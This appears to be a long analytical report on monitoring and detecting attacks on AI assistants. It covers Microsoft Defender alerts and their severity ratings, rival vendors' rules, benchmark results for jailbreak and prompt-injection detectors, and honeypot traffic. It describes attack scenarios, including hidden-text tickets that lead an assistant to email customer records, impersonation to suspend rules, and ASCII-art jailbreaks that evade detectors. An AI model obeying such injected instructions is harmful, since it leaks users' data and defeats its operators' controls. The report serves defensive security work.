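Suppose the router company runs its support assistant on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosting service for OpenAI's models. A customer asks for break-in instructions written as a scene in a novel, and Azure checks the request with Prompt Shields, Microsoft's prompt classifier. *Protecting Azure AI Workloads using Threat Protection for AI* (singhabhi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that Azure's content filter grades violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content on a four-level scale, but that the jailbreak check is binary. The check therefore gives a clumsy attempt and a skilled one the same result.

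Depending on the company's settings, Prompt Shields either blocks the prompt or annotates it and lets it through. Defender for Cloud then receives the verdict. Prompts don't pass through Defender, so it cannot slow the assistant down or stop an attack. It raises one alert for jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields blocked and another for those it only detected. The second alert covers attempts that got through because the company had not turned on blocking, and attempts that the classifier flagged with low confidence.

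The analyst sees a medium-severity alert labelled Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion, with the resource the customer targeted, an internet address, user details and suggested next steps. According to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, a setting called "user prompt evidence" controls whether alerts also include suspicious segments of prompts and responses. With the setting off, the alert gives her no text to check the verdict against. Even with it on, the segments may not be enough to judge a jailbreak that builds up over many messages.

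The user details also depend on the company's developers. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes optional fields that send the user's ID and IP address and the application's name with each prompt. If the developers leave these fields out, the request may seem to come from the support assistant's own server, and the analyst must identify the customer some other way.

Finally, the alert appears in Defender XDR, which may group it with others into an incident. According to Microsoft's *Incidents*, the alerts in an incident share an entity, such as a user, an IP address or a resource, or fit a known sequence of attack steps. If the same IP address also triggered a high-severity alert for using the anonymity network Tor, the jailbreak alert could be part of a high-severity incident, but only because of the Tor alert.

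If the prompt wasn't blocked, the analyst may have part of the model's answer. But neither of Microsoft's descriptions of the evidence mentions the assistant's tool requests, so she has to look for those elsewhere.

### Twenty-nine alerts, then sixteen

In early 2026, Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* listed 29 alerts, 17 for AI applications and 12 for agents built on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Microsoft rated 12 of the 29 high severity, 13 medium and four low. Ten of the agent alerts closely match an application alert, so the table combines them.

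| Alert | Severity | Tactics | Listed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known phishing link in the model's answer | High | Impact (Defacement) | Both |
| Phishing link of unclear origin | High | Impact (Defacement), Collection | Applications |
| Phishing link in a user's prompt | High | Collection | Both |
| Phishing link in a tool's response | High | Impact | Agents |
| ASCII smuggling (invisible instructions) | High | Impact | Both |
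| Access from Tor | High | Execution | Both |
| Access from a suspicious internet address | High | Execution | Both |
| Jailbreak attempt, blocked | Medium | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Both |
| Jailbreak attempt, detected but not blocked | Medium | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Both |
| Passwords or keys in the model's answer | Medium | Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration | Applications |
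| Suspicious user agent (the client program's name for itself) | Medium | Execution, Reconnaissance, Initial Access | Both |
| Unusual pattern of access | Medium | Execution, Reconnaissance, Initial Access | Applications |
| Suspicious administrative operation by a software account | Medium | Initial Access | Applications |
| Unusual sensitive data in answers | Medium | Collection | Applications |
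| Wallet attack: many identical requests, to run up costs | Medium | Impact | Applications |
| Wallet attack: unusual volume | Medium | Impact | Both |
| Anomalous tool invocation | Low | Execution | Applications |
| Reconnaissance of the model or agent | Low | Reconnaissance | Both |
| Leak of an agent's instructions | Low | Impact | Agents |

Sixteen of the original 29 alerts remain, of which six are rated high severity, eight medium and two low. Microsoft launched the Foundry agent alerts as a preview on 2 February 2026 and retired them on 1 July. Equivalent alerts now run on the logs of Agent 365, which needs its own licence. Miller (2026) notes in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* that this raises customers' costs. Microsoft also withdrew the alert for unusual sensitive data on 13 May. An alert for malicious content in an uploaded AI model has been in preview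 since 30 March, but Microsoft's announcement gives no severity for it.

The tactic labels describe the alerts only roughly. Microsoft matches Defender for Cloud's tactics to version 9 of ATT&CK, ten versions before the one that split Defense Evasion. It defines Execution as running code that the attacker controls, but it also applies the label to connecting to a model through Tor, which doesn't in itself run any code. An analyst who filters for Execution to find attacks that reached the model will get these connections but none of the jailbreaks.

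### What the ratings measure

Microsoft's *Understand security alerts* bases severity on how confident Microsoft is in the finding and in the malicious intent behind it. A high rating means that the resource is probably compromised. Medium means that suspicious activity might indicate a compromise. Low means that the activity may be innocent or that the attack was blocked. The definition doesn't include how much damage the attack could do, so a jailbreak gets the same rating on a chatbot that can only give opening hours as on an assistant that can read every customer's tickets.

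Microsoft rates a blocked jailbreak medium, although by this definition it should be low. The higher rating is defensible because an attacker who fails can reword the prompt and try again. Microsoft also says that Defender for Cloud doesn't usually report blocked attacks unless the case is interesting, so the alerts that do appear may deserve more than low priority.

That is a reason to show blocked attempts to the SOC, but not to give unblocked attempts the same rating, because the model received those prompts and may have answered them. An analyst with 40 medium-severity jailbreak alerts has to read the titles to find the attempts that could have worked. Some unblocked attempts could arguably be rated lower, since Prompt Shields let them through because detection confidence was low, but a single rating for the whole alert type can't reflect that either.

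The high rating for Tor makes sense because the router company's customers reach the assistant through its website, and only the company's server should call the model directly. A direct call from Tor therefore suggests that somebody has stolen the server's key. The evidence is also firm, because an address either belongs to the Tor network or does not. But Microsoft notes that Tor has legitimate uses, and a developer who tests the model through Tor would trigger the same alert. The connection also doesn't show what the caller did next.

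The phishing alerts have a similar problem. Suppose a customer receives an email that claims to come from the router company, pastes its link into the support chat and asks whether it is genuine. This is what a careful customer should do, but it also fits Microsoft's description of a high-severity alert for a phishing link in a user's prompt. Under the supercomputing centre's four categories, the alert would be real but harmless.

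The alert for an anomalous tool invocation is rated only low severity. It fires when an application tries to use a tool in a way that deviates from its expected behaviour, which can also happen after an ordinary software change, such as a new feature that lets the assistant look up deliveries. If it were rated high, the SOC would get an urgent alert after many such releases, and analysts would learn to ignore it.

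Still, this is the only application alert in the list about the assistant's use of its tools. If the ticket with the white text makes the assistant email ten tickets to a stranger, the unusual email request may be the best sign of it. Microsoft's ratings are defensible as a ranking of confidence but a poor order for triage, because a SOC that works strictly from high to low would look at the Tor connection and the customer's phishing question before the email request.

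### Poisoning seen through a phishing link

Microsoft's *Overview*, an early description of the product, lists data poisoning among the threats that the alerts cover, but none of the 29 alerts is based on observing training data. The alert closest to covering data poisoning fires when the model's answer contains a link that Microsoft already knows is used for phishing. Microsoft treats this as a sign that the application, the model or the data it can access is corrupt.

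anas_hadidi (2025), in *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, another post on Microsoft's security blog, labels this alert a "poisoning attack" but gives several possible causes. They include poisoned training data, an earlier attack that changed the application's knowledge sources, tampered system instructions and unauthorised access to the system. The remedies differ a great deal. The company might need to correct one help article or retrain the model.

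Inferring poisoning from its effects is sensible because the fake refund tickets look like real ones when they arrive, and a filter has little to distinguish them by. A known phishing link in an answer gives Defender something concrete to detect, and it threatens the customer who receives it whatever the cause. But checking only for these links can miss other poisoning. If someone puts a false bank account number in a help article, the assistant will repeat it without any link for Defender to recognise. A model trained to approve refunds after an odd phrase may not produce a link either.

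The newer alert for malicious content in uploaded models comes from scanning a model before anyone uses it. But Microsoft describes this scanning as a search for malware, unsafe operations, flaws in how the file loads and exposed secrets, which are all problems in the model's file. A model that has learned bad behavior from fake tickets can have none of these problems.

### One attack with two ratings

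Microsoft's alert list rates ASCII smuggling high and puts it under the Impact tactic. In the December 2025 blog post, anas_hadidi rates the same alert medium and puts it under Execution, Reconnaissance and Initial Access. The suspicious user agent alert, which comes just before it in the post, has the same rating and tactics. A copying error could plausibly explain the difference, or Microsoft may have changed the rating between the two publications.

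There are arguments for both ratings. Invisible instructions rarely get into a prompt by accident, which supports the high rating. But anas_hadidi points out that an innocent user may have pasted text without knowing what it contained, and the alert does not show that the model obeyed. Impact is the odder choice of tactic, because Microsoft defines it as reducing the availability or integrity of a system or its data, and a hidden instruction that the model ignores does neither.

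A live alert carries only one severity, so the disagreement causes problems when a team copies ratings from a document into its own systems. Suppose the SOC receives 30 of these alerts in a month. A dashboard built from the alert list would show 30 high-severity alerts and 30 cases of Impact. One built from the blog post would show no high-severity alerts, no Impact and 30 cases under each of three other tactics, so adding up the tactics would give 90 cases from 30 alerts. A manager could conclude from the first dashboard that attackers are damaging the company's systems, and from the second that they are still looking for a way in.

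Routing depends even more on whether an alert is rated medium or high. By default, Defender for Cloud emails subscription owners only about high alerts, so they would get an email about a Tor connection but not about a jailbreak. Expel, which monitors alerts for its customers, separates Defender for Cloud alerts rated high or critical from those rated lower. Changing the rating for ASCII smuggling from high to medium would move every such alert into the lower group, even though the attack is the same.

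Routing by the alert's identifier, here AI.Azure_ASCIISmuggling, avoids this, but the team should still check the spelling. In the early 2026 list, the identifiers for agent alerts began with "AI.Azure_Agentic", except the one for blocked jailbreaks, which lacked the initial "AI." If the product used the same spelling, a rule that looked for the full prefix would have missed that alert. Triggering a test alert is the surest way to learn what the product sends. Swift describes a notebook (a file of ready-made code) that does this, but only for jailbreaks, phishing links and suspicious user agents.

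### ATT&CK coverage and blind spots

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has mapped the product's AI alerts to ATT&CK. It credits them with detecting four techniques:

- Multi-hop Proxy (T1090.003), partially, through the Tor alert.
- Defacement (T1491), partially, through the alert for malicious links in answers.
- Unsecured Credentials (T1552), partially, through the alert for passwords and keys in answers.
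- Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004), significantly, through the two wallet attack alerts.

The mapping omits jailbreaks, although the centre's description of the product mentions them. This is probably because ATT&CK had no technique for prompt injection until October 2026. Readers who judged the product by this mapping would think it was best at detecting large bills. A mapping to ATLAS would include jailbreaks and prompt injection, and would show much better coverage for the same product.

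Neither kind of map shows whether the detection is switched on. Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI workloads (preview)* advises customers not to opt out of content filtering, because doing so can affect Defender's ability to detect attacks. A company might opt out anyway if the filter keeps blocking legitimate questions, such as those from customers who want to test their own router's security. The jailbreak alerts could then disappear, because they depend on Prompt Shields. Alerts based on internet addresses should continue, so the company could easily overlook the gap.

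Alerts can also fail to appear when the filter is on. In March 2026, a customer reported in *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts* (Bansal, 2026) that Prompt Shields was blocking his test jailbreaks but no alert had appeared after several days. A Microsoft moderator suggested checking the settings and said that blocked or low-risk activity may not always create an alert. This is one user's report, and a configuration error may explain it. But the moderator's answer fits Microsoft's statement that Defender usually doesn't raise alerts for blocked attacks, which makes the count of blocked jailbreaks a poor measure of how many people are trying.

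With the Agent 365 move, existing Agent 365 rules that companies had set to block attacks also stopped blocking on 1 July 2026, so companies had to define them again on a new policy page. Microsoft turned the alerts from those older rules into records that analysts can search. A SOC that relies on alerts will miss these records unless somebody writes a detection rule for them.

### Elastic, Google and AWS

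Elastic's rules for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, treat a blocked attempt differently, with a higher rating if the user persists. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024) covers a single request stopped by Bedrock's filters, called guardrails, and is rated low, with a risk score of 21. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) applies when one user keeps violating the guardrails during a session, and is rated medium, with a score of 47. The best argument for taking blocked attempts seriously is that the attacker may persist, and the higher rating requires evidence that he has. The second rule would miss an attacker who opens a new account for each attempt.

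Elastic also has rules for missing or weakened guardrails. *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) raises a medium-severity alert when a user makes several calls to a model within a minute that bypass the guardrails. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* is also rated medium. Elastic maps it to MITRE tactic TA0005, now called Stealth, although deleting a guardrail fits Defense Impairment better.

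Some of Elastic's ratings are as debatable as Microsoft's. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) rates repeated failed attempts to use models that the company has not allowed as high, with a score of 73, because the user may be trying to get around the limits of the approved models or run up costs. But these attempts failed, whereas deleting a guardrail, which Elastic rates medium, leaves later conversations unprotected. Elastic notes that engineers often change guardrails legitimately, which may explain the medium rating, but it also accepts that users may try a denied model because of a misunderstanding.

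Google Cloud lists about 70 types of AI threat finding in its Security Command Center, and none is for a jailbreak or prompt injection. They cover accounts, permissions, programs that run inside an agent's environment, and movements of data. One fires when an agent exports a Cloud SQL database to a public storage location. Such a finding doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the prompt, so it could catch the result of a new kind of injection. But these rules wouldn't detect a customer talking the model into writing burglary instructions. A company would need a separate prompt filter for that.

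Google also comes closer to detecting poisoning as it happens. Three of its findings flag documents imported into an AI search service's data store by an external user, from an external source, or across a network boundary the company has set. An alert at import comes before the assistant has given anyone a false answer. These findings would not catch an employee with normal access who plants a false bank account number.

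The vendors' severity scales measure different things. AWS's *Severity levels of GuardDuty findings* defines severity in Amazon's threat detection service as the potential risk to the customer's environment, on a scale from 1 to 10. Microsoft's severity ratings reflect confidence that a compromise has occurred. A company that uses both clouds and counts all its "high" alerts together is therefore combining probable compromises with findings that could be serious.

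Google Cloud's *Finding severities* describes a score that accounts for the affected resource, including how hard it would be for an attacker to reach something valuable from there. Google advises teams to consider this score before severity. Only vulnerabilities and misconfigurations receive the score, so a weakness on an important server can move up the list while an attack on the same server keeps its standard rating.

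### Microsoft's scale for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft considers consequences when it rates flaws in its own AI products. Under its severity classification for AI vulnerabilities, a prompt injection flaw is "critical" if an attacker could use it to steal another user's data, or to perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something or take some other action, the flaw is "important", one level lower. For most flaws that reveal information, severity depends on how confidential the information is.

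On this scale, the flaw behind the ticket with the white lettering would probably be rated important, because the injection takes effect when an employee asks for a summary. If the assistant read every new ticket automatically, the attacker could succeed without any action by staff, and the flaw would be rated critical. If Defender for Cloud raised an alert, it would be the same ASCII smuggling or jailbreak alert in both cases.

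The two scales also differ on smaller matters. Microsoft does not consider system prompt extraction a vulnerability, but Defender had a low-severity alert for attempts to do it to an agent. These positions are reasonably consistent, because an attacker who asks for the instructions may be preparing a more serious attack. Jailbreaks that only produce harmful text have no severity on the vulnerability scale. Microsoft only decides whether such content is in scope for investigation.

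A vulnerability rating cannot simply replace an alert rating, because it describes what a flaw would allow, even if nobody uses it, whereas an alert describes one event, which may be a failed attack. Engineers can also spend days assessing a flaw, but an alert needs a rating within seconds, when Defender may have no information about the assistant's tools. A SOC that knows its own assistants can add that information afterwards.

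### Re-rating one alert

Suppose Defender raises a medium alert for a jailbreak that it detected but did not block. In the prompt evidence, a customer claims to be one of the company's engineers, says the usual rules are suspended for a test, and tells the assistant to email him the ten latest tickets.

The analyst can re-rate the alert by asking what data the assistant can reach, what its tools can do without approval, and whether the model complied. The table shows one simple way to combine the answers. If the data and tools match different rows, she uses the lower one. The ratings are a matter of judgement, and a bank might set them higher.

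| What the assistant can reach | Model refused | Outcome unknown | Model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public help articles, with no tools | Low | Low | Medium |
| The customer's own records, or tools that wait for approval | Low | Medium | High |
| Other customers' records, or tools that act without approval | Medium | High | High, and an incident |

She first checks what data the assistant can reach. It uses the same ticket search for customers as for staff, so in principle it can fetch anybody's ticket. Its email tool can write to any address, and no employee has to approve the message. Both facts put the alert in the bottom row. She doesn't yet know what the model did, so she raises the alert from medium to high. She needed only an up-to-date record of what each assistant can do, not a log, so a company with such a record could automate this step.

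Then she looks at the assistant's reply and its tool requests. If it refused and requested nothing, she returns the alert to medium, because the customer may try again and a successful attempt would be harmful. If it fetched the tickets and sent them, she has an incident. The assistant may also have fetched the tickets and tried to email them, but the mail server rejected the address. In that case no data has left the company, but the alert stays high because the model complied and the attacker only needs to correct the spelling of the address.

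The same message sent to a chatbot that can search only public help articles would start at low severity. That chatbot has no tickets to send, so even if it complied fully, it would at worst produce an invented email. Defender would initially rate the alert medium for both assistants.

The scheme rates every unresolved jailbreak alert on a powerful assistant as high, so analysts will soon have too many high alerts if the classifier often mistakes ordinary questions for attacks. Software can reduce the number by checking, before an analyst sees the alert, whether the assistant requested any tools after the suspicious prompt. If the company keeps no record of those requests, the outcome stays unknown and the rating stays high. The company would then do better to change the assistant by limiting each customer's chat to that customer's own tickets and holding emails for approval. Later alerts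 would move up a row, and an attempt with an unknown outcome would be medium again.

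## Controlled tests of jailbreak and prompt injection detectors

Researchers can test a classifier on inputs they have already sorted into attacks and harmless text. They report its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier can detect every attack by flagging everything.

### From a score to a verdict

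A typical prompt classifier is a small language model trained further on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each input a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles an attack. The software flags any input that scores above a threshold, then blocks or annotates it, depending on the company's settings.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set the threshold. The team decides what false positive rate it can tolerate, scores a sample of harmless prompts, and sets the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. With 200 harmless prompts and a 5% limit, ten prompts score above the threshold. The team doesn't use attacks to set the threshold, so the detection rate is whatever share of attacks scores above it.

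Suppose the customer's story about breaking into a router, which is an attack, scores 0.7, and another customer's harmless complaint that her router "ignores all instructions" scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 flags only the attack, while 0.5 flags both messages and 0.8 flags neither. If the complaint scored 0.8, any threshold that caught the attack would also flag the complaint.

Small changes to a detector's threshold can greatly affect how many attacks it catches. Tehabsim and colleagues found that lowering one detector's threshold raised its detection rate for one family of jailbreaks from 11% to 100%, while its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the original threshold.

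Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate. Detection rates measured on fixed sets of attacks are therefore upper bounds.

### Jailbreaks and direct injections

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 19 detectors on 19,049 jailbreak prompts from four collections. Five were dedicated detectors, and the other 14 were general-purpose language models asked whether each prompt was harmful. Many of the prompts disguised a request, for example by encoding it, translating it into a rare language or wrapping it in a role play. The request itself was harmless in 1,945 prompts. The researchers also ran the detectors on 2,228 prompts, 462 of them attacks, from two prompt injection collections.

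| Detector | Jailbreaks detected | False positives | Injections detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (commercial detector) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard (open detector) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model from OpenAI) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

On jailbreaks, the dedicated detectors mostly reacted to how a prompt was disguised rather than what it asked for. That is a mistake if the company blocks flagged prompts, because a harmless question in an odd format should get through. But a SOC may want to know that somebody is sending encoded text to the support chat, whatever the text says, so 81.9% probably overstates the number of useless alerts. The rate is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because every harmless prompt in one collection is built around the same sentence.

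The general models did worse on injections, but the researchers had asked them about harm. A customer who tells the assistant to ignore its refund limit isn't asking for anything harmful in the usual sense. Asking the models about injection might have narrowed the gap.

Some attacks usually got past nearly all the detectors. When the researchers wrote the request in ASCII art, which forms large letters out of keyboard characters, 17 of the 19 detectors caught fewer than half of the attempts.

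### Injections in tool results

These results are a poor guide to how well a detector would catch the ticket with the white text, because a detector that protects an agent scores the ticket as the tool returns it, with field names, dates and perhaps other customers' records around the malicious line.

Liu tested 15 detectors on text of this kind, using AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. Both include the tool calls that correctly solve their tasks. Liu ran those calls without an AI model and recorded the results, which were harmless because nobody had tampered with the data. He then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as injected. This produced 585 harmless and 432 injected results for AgentDojo, and 1,533 harmless and 584 injected results for τ-bench. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden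 in emails, tables and programming answers, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected inputs.

The table shows how many injections four of the detectors caught when Liu set each threshold to give 1% false positives.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version, from Meta) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
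| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA results would choose PIGuard, which misses almost every AgentDojo injection. PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs but none of the attacks in Liu's test, explains the difference. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the three benchmarks, but its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions.

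Having seen an attack's wording in training helped a detector much less than having seen the input format. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. It caught 52% of the tool results containing those attacks and 56% of the tool results containing the other nine.

Liu also measured false positives at the detectors' default thresholds, which flagged from none to 93% of harmless tool results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless results and 67% of τ-bench's. An agent usually needs several tool results to finish a task, so if flagged results are blocked, one false alarm can stop it. Blocking at the 30% rate would have stopped 69% of AgentDojo's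 tasks.

Detectors with many false positives on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other, but detection rates on one benchmark poorly predicted those on the other. The router company could therefore learn much more from counting a detector's false positives on a few thousand of its own past tickets, nearly all of which should be harmless, than from the detection rate a vendor advertises.

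### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Most harmless text in these tests doesn't resemble an attack. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts that do resemble attacks because they discuss security, system prompts or role play. They took 872 from public collections of chats and instructions and wrote the other 600. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing the first labels and agreed on 199, so attacks mislabelled as harmless can't explain the results.

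On an ordinary test set, the best detector the researchers trained scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and it flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers had written.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. About a third of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, in the same range as the clearest attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, and the detector still flagged at least 23% of the public prompts on average.

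After the researchers added 419 harmless lookalikes to the training data, false positives on their own 600 prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt rather than harmless prompts in general. Instruction-like phrasing was a large part of the remaining problem. The original detector flagged 59% of public prompts with phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the others.

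Detectors differ widely in how often they flag NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three injection detectors to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts and found that they flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), several newer safety models flagged between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the number of suspicious words. Those models look for harmful content in general, so their lower rates on prompts with injection vocabulary are less surprising. A low rate is also only impressive if the model catches injections. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, flagged 18% of Shire and Kim's harmless lookalikes, fewer than their own detectors did, but it caught only 42% of the injections in their ordinary test set.

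The router company shouldn't expect a third of its customers to trigger alerts, since few of them write about system prompts. But more of them will trigger alerts than a florist's customers would. Customers who are locked out of a router ask how to get past its password, and some technically minded ones paste in configuration files full of commands.

### Thresholds on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of well-written instructions, and then applied them to prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. MTK, a detector that examines a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model. On a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model they tested exceeded the 5% limit.

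Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5% but also reduced detections. With Llama 2 as the model, MTK's average detection rate across 12 types of jailbreak fell from 97% to 57%. When the researchers lowered the false positive limit to 1%, none of the four detectors that use a model's internal activity averaged more than 42% detection on any model. A company that sees 97% detection and 5% false positives in a test report may get either rate, but not both at once, on its own traffic.

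### A million prompts a day

A detector that stays within its false positive limit can still produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its classifier detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate. It will catch 90 attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real attacks.

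| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The share of alerts that are real is called precision. If *p* is the proportion of prompts that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

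In the example, *p* is 0.0001, so precision depends mainly on *f*, even when *f* is small. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting false positives by a factor of ten would increase it to 8.3%. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless prompt in 11,000. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1% for this reason, but many published tests go no lower than 1% or 5%.

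A detector's precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector would have a precision of 89% if one prompt in ten were hostile, but 7% if one in a thousand were. Test sets are often about half attacks, so precision measured in a test is a poor guide to precision in a live service.

If an analyst needed one minute per alert, the 10,089 daily alerts would take 168 hours to review. That would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts, which is at least twice the staff of a typical SOC.

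Adding a second detector can increase false alerts. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for agents that browse the web, found that combining detectors so that any one of them could raise an alert caught more attacks. But the false positive rates nearly added up, because different detectors flagged different harmless text. Two detectors that each have a 1% false positive rate could therefore produce almost 20,000 false alerts a day. The finding also suggests that raising an alert only when both detectors agree should remove most of the false alerts, but this would miss every attack that only one of them catches.

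Calculating precision requires the number of hostile prompts, which nobody running a real service knows. A company can count alerts and check a sample of them, but it can't count the attacks its classifier missed. It should therefore calculate precision for a range of plausible numbers of hostile prompts.

### Whether a detected attack would have worked

A test normally counts an attack as detected if the classifier flags it, whether or not the attack would have fooled a model. Waibl and colleagues did this deliberately, since a filter should stop anything dangerous before anyone knows whether the attack works. Most attempts would have failed anyway, so the word "detected" may mislead an analyst into thinking the classifier prevented harm. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK*, the paper behind PIAtlas, that only about 2% of the distinct attacks submitted to two public prompt injection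 competitions achieved their objective.

Biswas directly measured whether attacks worked. He gave 210 documents containing hidden instructions to two small open models and asked for summaries. The models followed the hidden instructions in 41% and 43% of cases. The attacks that the two larger detectors caught had worked 37% to 46% of the time, and the attacks they missed had worked 38% to 44% of the time. Their verdicts were therefore almost no help in identifying which attacks were dangerous. The models had no other defence, so the success rates would probably be lower against a well-protected assistant.

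Jailbreak success is also hard to score. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content that somebody could act on. They therefore report how many attack prompts each detector caught and make no claim about how much harm it prevented.

None of these tests included an analyst, so a correct flag counts as a success even if it would have arrived after 110 false ones, when a tired analyst might close it within seconds. A detector with a lower detection rate could protect a company better if it raised few enough alerts for analysts to read each one properly. Testing that would require analysts to work through a realistic queue containing a known number of attacks.

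### Blocking without an analyst

Supporters of prompt classifiers can reply that precision is the wrong measure, because most verdicts don't need human review. In the example of a million prompts, blocking stops 90 of the 100 attacks but also refuses 9,999 harmless prompts. A customer who gets a refusal can usually rephrase the question.

Blocking is also cheap. In Waibl and colleagues' test, PIGuard cost about $66 per million prompts, compared with $1,049 for GPT-5.2. It took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on most of the collections. A filter at that price can be worth having even if it isn't very good. Even in Biswas's test, the two larger detectors stopped 32% to 47% of the injections that worked.

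The reply is convincing for a public chatbot that answers questions, but weaker for agents, where one false alarm can end a task halfway through. A company that used one of the worse detectors in Liu's test on its agents would soon switch it off. Liu recommends combining detectors with defences that limit what an agent can do. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes one such combination for assistants that retrieve documents. The system wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly technical text that reads like instructions, but a later check of the model's answer let some of them through.

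The precision a company needs depends on what the alert triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against impersonation, gives the example that more false alarms are acceptable for calling a customer back before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. The support assistant could similarly hold an email for approval whenever the classifier has flagged something earlier in the conversation. Checking and sending a held email takes an employee a few seconds, while a full investigation takes an analyst much longer, so alerting an analyst requires stronger evidence than holding an email.

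Checking the assistant's tool requests, as in the re-rating example, can supply that evidence. Suppose the software blocks or logs all 10,089 flagged prompts but alerts the SOC only when the assistant then tries to email an outside address. If that happened after 45 of the 90 attacks and 50 of the 9,999 harmless prompts, analysts would get 95 alerts a day, and 47% of them would be real, even though the classifier would be no more accurate. The rule would miss the customer with the router story, because a jailbreak that only produces text involves no email. The company would have to find those cases by reading a sample of the log.

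## Attacks recorded in deployed systems

Decoy servers, incident databases and detailed accounts of single attacks provide evidence of which attacks people attempt against working systems and how far those attempts get. Controlled tests can't provide this, because they measure how detectors handle attacks that researchers have chosen.

### Eighty-four days of traffic to a decoy

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is at least slightly suspicious. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded language models on one's own machines. Ollama does not require a password by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 copies that anyone can reach.

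The honeypot did not run a model. One version returned fixed replies, while the other kept a record of each visitor's actions and could answer simple requests, such as sums. The researchers ran both versions in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and on a university network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four honeypots recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 IP addresses.

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
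|---|---|---|
| Finding out which software and models the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Running a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Elzer and colleagues give no overall share for attacks on the model, but their counts allow a rough estimate. More than half of the 56,063 requests to run a model were arithmetic, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", which is a simple way to check that a real model is answering. Another 4,305 prompts, or 1.5% of all traffic, asked about the model or its system, tried to recover earlier messages or requested harmful content. That figure overstates the share of attacks because it includes questions like "What model are you exactly?" Only 19 prompts asked for harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

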